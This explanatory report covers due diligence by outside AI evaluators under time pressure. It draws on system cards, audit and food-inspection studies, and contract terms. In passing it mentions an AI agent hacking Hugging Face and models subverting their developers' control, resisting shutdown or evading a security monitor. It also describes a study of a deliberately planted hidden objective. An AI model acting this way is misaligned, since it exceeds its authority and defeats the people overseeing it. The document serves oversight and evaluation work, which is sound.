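# Due diligence by outside AI evaluators who are hired late or pressed for time

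## Who the outside evaluators are and why they are called in late

Outside AI evaluators are people and organisations that test an AI system, or check its developer's safety claims, without belonging to the company that built it. Most of the systems they examine come from frontier AI developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. The developer usually decides who may test a model, for how long and with what help. Many of these reviews are late engagements, which begin after the release date is set or after the event they are meant to examine, so a lack of time limits what the evaluator can check.

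While training a model, a developer saves copies called checkpoints, which can differ in what they are able and willing to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* says an evaluation typically puts a series of questions or scenarios to the system and analyses the responses. Some evaluations measure what the system can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for troublesome behaviour such as lying, or examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. On release, the developer often publishes a system card, a report on how it built and tested the model. Cards can change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, lists revisions on three later days that month, including one to correct health-test scores from a misconfigured evaluation.

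METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a task an AI system can finish on its own. SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Apollo Research looks for deception, and Pattern Labs, a security firm, tests for skill at attacking computer networks. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American body now called CAISI. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in which nine countries and the European Union work on common methods. The network calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

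Developers use evaluators' results to fix safeguards and to decide whether to release a model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that companies increasingly cite outside evaluations when they tell governments and customers that a model is safe enough to deploy. UK AISI says both governments and businesses need sound measurement. Hardly any of these readers could repeat the tests before release, so they depend on how much the evaluator examined.

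Due diligence is the amount of investigation a reviewer must do before others can reasonably rely on the reviewer's conclusion. A house-buyer who relies on a surveyor, for example, expects the surveyor to have gone inside the house, though not to be certain about the drains.

A rule-maker can define how much diligence is enough with a fixed minimum or a flexible standard. A fixed minimum applies to every review whatever the circumstances, as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour applies to every driver in a town. A flexible standard requires what is reasonable in the circumstances and leaves someone to judge each case, like the duty to drive with care, which may mean driving slower than 50 in fog.

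Existing AI texts give some guidance on access and time but set no fixed minimum for testing time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which binds the developers that sign it, calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues criticise it for not explaining what that means in practice. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an appendix to the Code calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group, says that a substantially novel system often needs at least 20.

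### The record of short engagements

Outside evaluators have mostly had far less than 20 business days, but in the first well-known case the problem was limited access to the model. Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. According to OpenAI's system card, which METR quotes in a later statement about the work, the team tested several versions of the model but could not fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that was released. That version was better at solving problems and could handle longer inputs, and OpenAI acknowledges in the card that these improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. It adds that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final model. METR says that nobody should consider it to have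 "audited" GPT-4. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and knew of no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to release.

By 2025, OpenAI's system cards were stating how long outside evaluators had to test a model. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days, ran quick experiments on it, and got results that seemed in line with the benchmark figures OpenAI had shared. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) says METR worked on those two models for 15 days, again using earlier checkpoints. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied more material. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist", a set of questions for OpenAI, and says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

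Several of the remaining durations come from the list by miclchen, who compiled it with an AI model, spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the originals. These durations are somewhat less trustworthy than figures taken directly from the system cards.

| Release | Evaluator | Time | Version tested | Material from the developer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | METR's predecessor | — | Several early versions, not the final one | — | METR |
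| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint | Some internal results, with explanation | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Some internal results, with explanation | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | First checkpoint received four weeks before release | Answers to the assurance checklist | miclchen; METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Under a week | An early snapshot (UK AISI) | — | Charnock and colleagues; miclchen |
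| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; a one-week window | — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; a one-week window | — | — | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | — | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days, after OpenAI had agreed to 5 | A pre-release version | — | NPR |

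These figures do not show a steady decline, since the longest review, of GPT-5, falls in the middle of the period. Even in that review, the evaluation itself took about 15 business days. Some of the figures give the period in which the evaluator had access, and others the period in which it worked. Calendar days also overstate the working time a developer allowed. SecureBio's eight days on GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, included only six weekdays. For many other releases, nobody has published a duration. The known cases show that reviews of a week or less happen repeatedly, at more than one developer and to government institutes as well as non-profits, but they cannot establish an average.

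The Financial Times gave a harsher account in April 2025. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that staff and testing groups had recently had only days to assess OpenAI's models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the newspaper's comparison with GPT-4, which was tested for six months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* applies the claim about having only days for testing to o3 in particular.

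According to OpenAI's card, published five days after the newspaper's report, METR spent 15 days on o3 and o4-mini. Both accounts may be right, since the card's figure is for one evaluator, while the newspaper's claim was about staff and testing groups in general. The comparison with GPT-4 also needs care, because even with six months of testing, the outside team did not get to see the final model.

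Access to the right version has improved in at least one later case. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model that OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026. SecureBio tested several checkpoints with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, as well as a variant without the trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Its main results concern a checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate". This is much better to test than an early snapshot, but SecureBio still had to rely on OpenAI's word that the checkpoint matched the product, which only OpenAI was in a position to know.

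### Why the time is short

The Financial Times's sources cited competition as the cause, saying OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. When a developer chooses a launch date with rivals in mind, outside evaluators get whatever days remain. Charnock and colleagues note that a longer evaluation also ties up the developer's employees and can interfere with its release schedule.

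Models also keep changing until launch, so evaluators would be short of time even at a company with no rivals. The developer can share an early checkpoint, which gives the evaluator time to test a model that customers will never use, or wait for the launch candidate and leave little time for testing. For Claude Opus 4.6, miclchen records that Apollo Research received checkpoints on 24 and 26 January, before the release on 5 February. Good evaluation practice adds to the time pressure. SecureBio says in its published principles that it assesses snapshots as close as possible to the form the developer will deploy, and these exist only near the end of development.

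Few organisations can do this work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because the work of any role without one goes unaudited. Few non-profits could assemble such a team for a frontier developer, and certainly not at a fortnight's notice.

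Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the rush to the companies having "all the bargaining power", since no law requires outside evaluation or specifies how extensive it should be. An evaluator that objects to the terms can refuse them, but then it doesn't get to examine the model, and the developer can launch anyway.

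Developers have their own reasons for limiting access. An evaluator with deep access might leak trade secrets or learn how to get around the safety filters. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal something about its size and design. Secure arrangements also take staff time, which the company may not have to spare. Charnock and colleagues, who set out these concerns, think developers can probably manage them with methods already common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and a dedicated liaison officer. Security concerns explain limits on the depth of access better than limits on its length, because someone trusted to question a model for five days is not obviously much more dangerous on the twentieth.

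The developer's control over access is probably the most important of these causes. A company that had to allow 20 business days would plan its launch around them, and if its rivals had to do the same, none would be at a disadvantage. SecureBio's experience with Astra also suggests this, because neither a shortage of evaluators nor their lack of skill explains why an agreed five days became four. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer for months with access close to an employee's, would in principle avoid the late start.

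Developers reply that outside review is only the last and smallest part of the testing. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI says it ran automated evaluations throughout training and on early checkpoints, then a final round on the launched model. For Astra, OpenAI required the model to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether it acts as its makers intend, before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessments as a complement to internal teams' work, useful "where appropriate".

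This reply has some merit. OpenAI did not regard GPT-4.5 as a frontier model and found it weaker than its existing reasoning models on most of its tests of dangerous capability, so seven days on it is easier to defend than seven days on a record-setting model. But while continuous internal testing is a reason to think somebody examined the model carefully, it doesn't give outsiders independent grounds for believing the results, which is what they wanted from the evaluator. In its section on METR, the GPT-4.5 card warns that tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances by third parties, and it suggests testing during development as one remedy. If testing does continue throughout development, an outside evaluator could join it earlier.

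### Three situations

The engagements so far have all been pre-release reviews, in which the evaluator has a working model and can run its own tests. The pressure comes from the launch date. The evaluator could often find problems in the third week that it missed in the first, but the launch may come before then.

A reviewer of a written risk report has a different task, which is to judge whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that the risk from a model is acceptable. The developer bases that argument on its own test results and its account of its safeguards. The reviewer may never use the model, and nearly everything under review is documentation supplied by the developer. When the review is late, the company has already reached its conclusion and may have acted on it. Some reviews before release include a little of this work, as METR's checklist for GPT-5 did. The GPT-4.5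 card reports that METR sees promise in outside evaluations that verify a developer's internal results.

An investigation after an incident starts even later. One such incident occurred in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then put stricter controls on its own training and evaluations. Investigators cannot establish what happened in an incident by running the same model again, because the new run may go differently. They need logs, which the developer holds and may not have kept in full, and access to the employees who can explain them. A remark by Chiodo about audits in general, reported by Krywko, is especially relevant to these investigations. Chiodo said that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors first need access to people.

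## What time pressure does to the quality of a check

For people who rely on an evaluation, a short engagement is a problem only if hurried evaluators miss more than unhurried ones. Most of the evidence on this comes from financial auditors and food inspectors, whose work produces thousands of similar records that researchers can compare. AI evaluators have published far fewer reports, and the models they examined differ so much that comparing a one-week review with a three-week review would show little about the effect of the extra time.

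Missed faults are hard to count in any field because a reviewer who overlooks one leaves no record of it. Researchers instead look for suspicious patterns in accounts that an auditor approved, measure how auditors respond to a test case, or compare how many faults the same inspector reports when hurried and when not. They can also plant a fault and see who finds it.

### Financial auditors

Pietsch and Messier (2017) distinguish budget pressure, which comes from having too few paid hours, from deadline pressure, which comes from a fixed end date. They cite earlier work suggesting that deadlines may be the larger threat to audit quality. An AI evaluator hired just before a launch is mostly under deadline pressure, which a bigger fee does not relieve.

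The American stock-market regulator, the SEC, created a natural experiment when it cut the time larger listed companies had to file their annual reports from 90 days after the end of the financial year to 75, and later to 60 for the largest. In *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017) used published annual reports to measure the effect on earnings quality, which is roughly how faithfully a company's reported profit reflects its business. Earnings quality fell, but only where the new deadline reduced the number of days between the year-end and the auditor's report. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign of worse audits. There was no measurable harm where auditors had already been finishing early, which makes lost time a more convincing cause than a general change in accounting that year. The damage was greater among the smaller of the affected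 companies. It was also greater after the first change of deadline than after the second, perhaps because auditors had learned to plan for a tighter timetable.

The main weakness of this study is that the deadline also hurried the companies' own accountants. If they prepared worse accounts, earnings quality would have fallen even if the auditors were as careful as before. The SEC's reforms of 2003 and 2004 also added to the work. *Unexpected Consequences*, a study of their effects on other companies, reports that the reforms increased the time needed to prepare and audit the accounts while shortening the time available.

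Too many clients at once can have a similar effect. López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, studied the auditors' busy season, which follows the common financial year-end of 31 December, using 8,384 firm-years (one company's accounts for one year) from 2006 to 2009. Busy-season companies had larger abnormal accruals, which are entries for income not yet received or costs not yet paid that are bigger than the state of the business would explain. They were also more likely to meet or beat certain profit targets. Both can be signs that managers adjusted the figures and the auditor let them. These patterns were stronger where more of an auditor's clients shared the same year-end. But companies with a December year-end may differ from the rest in other ways, and the study measured the clustering of clients' year-ends, not the hours spent on each audit.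 Neither this study nor the one on filing deadlines can be used to calculate how many errors auditors missed.

*The Effect of Risk Misstatement on the Propensity to Commit Reduced Audit Quality Acts* (Coram, Ng and Woodliff, 2004) reports an experiment on individual auditors that varied the tightness of the time budget and the risk that the accounts were wrong. It measured the auditors' propensity to accept doubtful evidence and to stop partway through a sample they had selected for testing. Under time pressure, auditors were less likely to do one of these things when the risk was high, but not the other. Coram and colleagues suggest that auditors may be choosing strategically which corners to cut. Because the experiment measured propensity rather than conduct on real audits, it is better evidence about where hurried auditors cut corners than about how many errors they miss.

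The quality of a check may not fall in proportion to the time lost. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), which used data from practising auditors, found that corner-cutting became sharply more frequent as budgets approached what the auditors considered unattainable. The study's weakness is that the auditors themselves judged how tight the budgets were, and someone who has cut corners has a reason to remember the budget as impossible.

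Perry (2015), in a dissertation based on questionnaires, even concludes that time pressure improves auditors' judgment, while a heavy workload does not. The results on workload were not consistently significant, so the contrast is tentative. Perry explains the contrast by an old finding in psychology that performance improves with stress up to a point and then declines. This is compatible with the 1996 survey, since an impossible deadline may do great harm even if a demanding but feasible one does none. If AI evaluators respond the same way, losing one day out of five matters much more than losing one out of twenty.

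### Food inspectors

The most precise estimates of this effect come from restaurant kitchens. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed 12,017 inspections of 3,399 food businesses by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois, and Camden County in New Jersey. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same business, so neither a lenient inspector nor a permanently dirty kitchen could account for the results. They used the length of each business's previous inspection to estimate whether a visit was likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time.

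Ibanez and Toffel give the final estimates in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. Critical violations are those that contribute more directly to illness or injury.

| Outcome | For each extra hour already spent inspecting that day | When the visit was likely to overrun the working day |
|---|---|---|
| All violations cited | 3.7% fewer | 5.0% fewer |
| Critical violations | 2.9% fewer (weak evidence) | No clear change |
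| Other violations | 4.3% fewer | 6.3% fewer |
| Length of the inspection | 3.1% shorter | 4.3% shorter |
| Violations cited per hour | 1.9% fewer | No clear change |

The average inspection lasted 63 minutes and produced 2.4 citations, so a 5% reduction means about one citation lost in every eight visits. The loss was larger, about 10%, for visits likely to overrun by more than an hour and a half.

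The last two rows of the table help explain the losses. Inspectors who were about to run late left sooner, but they found violations at about their usual rate while they were in the kitchen. Inspectors who had already worked for several hours also made shorter visits, and they found fewer violations per hour, which Ibanez and Toffel attribute to fatigue. An AI evaluator facing a launch date is more like the inspector who is about to run late, since the work stops early even if nobody is tired.

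Inspectors who were short of time seem to have dropped the less serious violations first, and the auditors in Coram's experiment were similarly selective. The evidence for this is not strong, because the estimate for critical violations is consistent with anything from about 9% fewer citations to 4% more. Even if hurried reviewers do protect the most important checks, they have to know which those are. A food inspector has a list of critical violations, based on many years of people getting ill. The evaluator of a new AI model has a much poorer guide to where the worst problem will be, and may well cut the wrong checks.

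Nobody reinspected the kitchens to count the actual violations, so Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors sometimes overlook violations but don't invent them, which would mean that fewer citations indicate more misses. Their interviews with inspectors supported this assumption. They also considered whether inspectors saved the cleanest places for the end of the day, but the businesses whose inspections were likely to overrun had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous inspection, against 2.3 for the others. The order of visits would therefore, if anything, have hidden the effect.

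The published article, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, gives a larger figure, that inspectors could detect 11% more violations, but only part of this increase is due to time. Inspectors are also stricter just after visiting a business with many violations, and the estimate assumes both that this effect doubles and that the effects of the daily schedule disappear. The effects of time alone are modest. They also come from small variations in a routine visit of about an hour, so it would be unsafe to extrapolate from them to an AI review that lasts one week instead of four.

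### A hidden objective in a language model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. Four teams that did not know the aim then had a few days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Because the researchers had planted the aim themselves, they could tell for certain which teams found it. Three teams could examine the model's internal weights and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed to find it.

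All four teams had the same time limit, so the exercise is better evidence about access than about time. Even the evidence about access is limited, because only one team had restricted access and it may have been unlucky or less experienced. The exercise does suggest that a few days can be enough for skilled people with deep access who have been told to look for something wrong. In a real review, though, the evaluator doesn't know whether there is anything to find or when to stop looking.

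None of these studies randomises the time given to evaluators of frontier models. Such an experiment is possible in principle, and researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat have already randomised other working conditions of real auditors, including who chose and paid them. For AI, researchers could plant the same flaw in copies of one model, give the copies to teams of similar skill, and randomly assign each team a week or a month. They would need many teams from a field of a few dozen organisations, and a month of each team's work is expensive. Until someone runs the experiment, estimates of what an evaluator loses by having five days instead of twenty have to rest on an understanding of how reviewers use their time.

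### Fewer tests

A shorter review allows fewer tests. If a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of runs of the same scenario, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, 100 runs give about a 10% chance of seeing it, 1,000 runs give 63%, and 3,000 runs give 95%. An evaluator that sees no misbehaviour in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, and a 1% rate could still be far too high for a model that millions of people will use.

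Automation can make up much of this loss. Software can run thousands of tests at once if the developer allows enough queries and somebody pays for the computing. Automation helps less with a new kind of test, because somebody must design the scenario, try it out, and check that the scoring counts the right things. An evaluator who skips these steps may repeat the same mistake across thousands of tests. More staff can design several tests side by side, but each test still has to be tried and corrected.

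### Weaker elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. When elicitation is poor, the model scores below its real ability, and running more tests doesn't correct the error. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking problems with well-made tools, but only 30% with the tools an evaluator put together on the first day. A thousand more runs with those tools will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

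Evaluators improve elicitation by running the model, reading its failed attempts, changing the prompt or the tools, and trying again. Each round depends on what the last one revealed. Several people can pursue different ideas in parallel, automated systems can try many prompts, and the developer can save days by sharing what its staff have learned about getting the best from the model. But some rounds must still follow others, and training the model further also takes time, if the developer allows it (OpenAI did not for GPT-4).

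When a shortage of time leads to weak elicitation, reassuring conclusions suffer most. If a hurried evaluator gets a model to do something dangerous, more time would not have made that finding untrue. A failed attempt may mean that the model can't do it, or only that nobody found the right way to ask. A developer about to launch a product is usually hoping for the reassuring kind of conclusion.

### Less follow-up of anomalies

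Tests often produce results that make no sense at first, such as a model doing worse with better tools or refusing a question in one run and answering it in the next. Such a result may be a fault in the test or the most important finding of the review. To find out, the evaluator has to read the full record of the run, repeat it with small changes, and often ask the developer how it set the model up. Even the company that runs an evaluation can miss a misconfiguration, as OpenAI did with the health-test scores it corrected after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card.

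Financial auditors have trouble at the same stage. Lambert and colleagues surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who stressed that it was hard to receive and evaluate complicated valuations under time pressure, and to resolve corrections to the accounts. Both tasks involve waiting for other people. An AI evaluator may likewise wait two days for the one engineer who can explain a strange result, and a five-day review may leave time for only one or two such exchanges.

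Extra staff can pursue several anomalies at once, and software can search the records for similar cases, but neither makes the developer's engineers reply sooner. Extra staff may also have to be taken off work for other clients. When the SEC shortened its deadlines, auditors with many clients under the new rules took longer over their other clients, according to *Unexpected Consequences*. AI evaluators could face the same problem when two developers launch in the same fortnight.

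### Readier acceptance of explanations

When an evaluator asks about an anomaly, the developer usually has an explanation, and it is usually true. Checking the explanation takes longer than writing it down. The problem is familiar in auditing. *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type, and the incidence of reduced audit quality practices* (Gundry and Liyanarachchi, 2007) examines two bad practices among auditors in New Zealand: "accepting a weak client explanation" and signing off a step of the audit before finishing it.

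A client's public commitments can make auditors more accommodating. Companies sometimes announce their annual profits before the audit is complete, much as an AI developer may set a launch date before the evaluators report. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* describes a controlled experiment with audit partners and senior managers. The early announcement made them more inclined towards management's goals and less likely to recommend corrections afterwards. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the result, given the participants' seniority, but they didn't risk losing a client as they might in a real audit.

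More staff would probably not help much, since the lead reviewer still has to tell the client that something already announced is wrong. Automated tools can compare an explanation with the logs if the developer hands them over, but they can't make the reviewer more willing to deliver that news. More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check. In the experiment, the harm disappeared when the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, took the initiative in talking to the auditors. An AI evaluator would need a similar ally at the developer who hears the findings directly and has the authority to postpone a launch.

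## Deciding whether to accept, and on what terms

An evaluator has the most influence over a late review before agreeing to it. Once the work begins, the developer controls access and has often announced the launch, so the evaluator can only choose how to use the remaining days. An evaluator can respond to a request by accepting it, accepting a narrower task, asking for a later date, or refusing.

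An invented case, which later sections continue, illustrates the choice. A developer is about to release a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. The developer's staff already use the agent, and a second AI system, the monitor, watches what it does. The developer claims that the monitor covers all internal use of the agent and catches at least 95% of the agent's attempts to get around security restrictions. The developer asks a team of four evaluators to check this claim in the last ten working days before the launch. It offers them the agent, the monitor, a 30-page report of its own tests and two engineers to answer questions.

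A team of four with ten days has 40 person-days in total, but it can test for only five of the ten days. The team will need a day to get its accounts working and two days to write the report, and the developer wants another two to look for confidential material.

### What to settle before signing

A promised number of days means little unless both sides agree on when the period starts. SecureBio, for example, lost a day of its agreed time with GPT-6 Astra. A fair clause would start the period when the evaluators can first run the model, and would move the end date if they got access late. A developer with a public launch date may not accept that, but it has less reason to object to a weaker clause that lets the evaluators publish how many days they actually had.

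The evaluators should also ask which version they will get, how it differs from the product, and whether the developer will change it during the review. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system on the company's premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they assessed the system as it existed on or before 21 July, the day they started, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

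The depth of access the team needs depends on the claim. In the invented case, the team can estimate how often the monitor catches the agent by running the two together. This testing cannot establish that the monitor covers every place where staff use the agent, so the team also needs records of where the agent runs and somebody who can explain them. The two engineers offered may be the right people, or they may be too busy with the launch to reply. In a ten-day review, a promise to answer within one working day is probably more useful than several extra contacts. The team should also find out whether it can talk to staff without a manager present.

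The METR and Redwood exercise was weakest on publication. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although CNA reports that they expected more transparency in future. A right to redact is easier to defend if the evaluators can at least mark each redaction and explain how it affects the conclusion.

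The fee should be due whatever the evaluators find, and also if they stop because the access failed. Both sides should decide in advance what will happen if time runs out. The developer might extend the access, or the evaluators might publish what they have with a list of what they didn't cover. If the two sides wait until the last day to decide, the developer will know the interim results and have a reason to prefer one option over the other.

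### The published minimum terms

Evaluators can use existing documents as a starting point for negotiating these terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The Forum followed it on 18 September 2026 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice addresses similar issues.

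| | AEF-1 | Letter of the AI Evaluator Forum | EU Code, as Charnock and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Often at least 20 business days for a substantially novel system | No number | At least 20 business days for most systemic risks and evaluation methods |
| Access to the model | Enough to assess the characteristics under test, with fine-tuning if users can fine-tune | Equivalent to that of the developer's highly privileged employees | "Appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative |
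| Information | System prompt, training process and data, internal test results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant | The same data and tools as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Model specification, system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, where appropriate |

It is unclear whether the Code strictly requires developers to give evaluators 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues say in one place that this figure "is appropriate" for most model evaluations, and in another that the Code requires signatories to provide it. The looser reading seems more likely, because a figure for most cases allows for exceptions. On that reading, a signatory must give evaluators appropriate time, normally 20 business days, but can argue that a particular risk or method needs less. Charnock and colleagues presume that 20 days is normal for evaluations of loss of control,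 hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team of four could therefore cite the Code when asking for ten more days, but probably could not rely on it to get them.

The Forum's letter is most useful for the terms that the table leaves out. Its first condition is that evaluators should be independent, keeping full editorial control, having no other significant business with the developer, and accepting no payment that depends on their findings. The second is that developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. The third is that evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to have unfiltered communication with the company's board. Redactions should be time-limited and made only for specified reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual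 property. The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. The fifth is the employee-level access shown in the table and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, already conflicts with the first condition. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

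The letter is not binding, and it concerns evaluators who work inside a company for a long time. A team with ten days could make little use of a senior employee's access, because it lacks the years that employee has had to learn where everything is. But the letter's conditions on editorial control, payment and redaction apply just as well to a short review and take up none of its time.

### How much access to ask for

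The two sides can easily disagree about what words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" mean. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make the discussion more concrete, and they believe the levels correspond to the Code's three meanings of "appropriate".

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Put questions to the model and read its answers and reasoning; use checkpoints and versions without refusal training; switch filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
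| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune the model, and see the probabilities of its next words and the responses of its safety filters | Also tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings, and test the filters directly | Also full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

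The levels are descriptive and based on public information about what companies had provided by January 2026. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly achievable for developers. They found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

The treatment of time is the weakest part of the scheme. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum time, yet AL1 is described as leaving evaluators too little time to repeat tests or design their own, while AL2 supposedly allows both. A longer minimum for AL2 would separate the levels better, though the difference may come from the tools instead. The scheme also has no level for a ten-day review, which is what many evaluators are offered.

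Its discussion of trade-offs is more useful to them. A developer that can't provide more days can partly make up for it with deeper access. For example, evaluators who can see the probability of each answer need fewer runs to get a precise estimate. The team of four could ask for the monitor's suspicion score on each of the agent's actions, instead of just whether it raised an alarm. They could then distinguish attempts the monitor nearly missed from those it caught easily. More documents are a poorer substitute, since people with little time can't read them. Deeper access can't fully replace time either, because evaluators usually need longer to make use of additional tools.

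### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

The most detailed terms so far are in the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with four organisations that it describes as embedded assessors. Two months earlier, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Apollo Research has the best-documented agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms at length. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months on whether models try to subvert their developer, meaning that they undermine the mechanisms meant to align and control them or their successors. Apollo will assess four claims:

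1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo Research had already published nearly the same list on 1 October in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which suggests that the evaluator did much to frame the question. In the October version, the fourth claim was that subversive reasoning would be "detected" rather than "detectable". That is harder to satisfy, because a company may be able to detect something and still miss it. The difference may only be loose drafting, but an evaluator should settle such wording before signing.

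If all six people work full-time, four months is roughly 500 person-days, or about 125 per claim. The invented team has 40 person-days for its one claim, and only 20 of those are for testing.

Apollo has access to relevant code and datasets, training records that include the model's rewards and any available reasoning, and intermediate checkpoints, which it can query. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research as saying that only this kind of material can establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down. The access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

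OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee raises confidential matters relevant to the research, Apollo has to end the conversation and go through OpenAI.

Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This is a clear improvement on the summer exercise, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. But TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo objected to the redaction term, and notes that outsiders will struggle to verify conclusions if they can't see the evidence.

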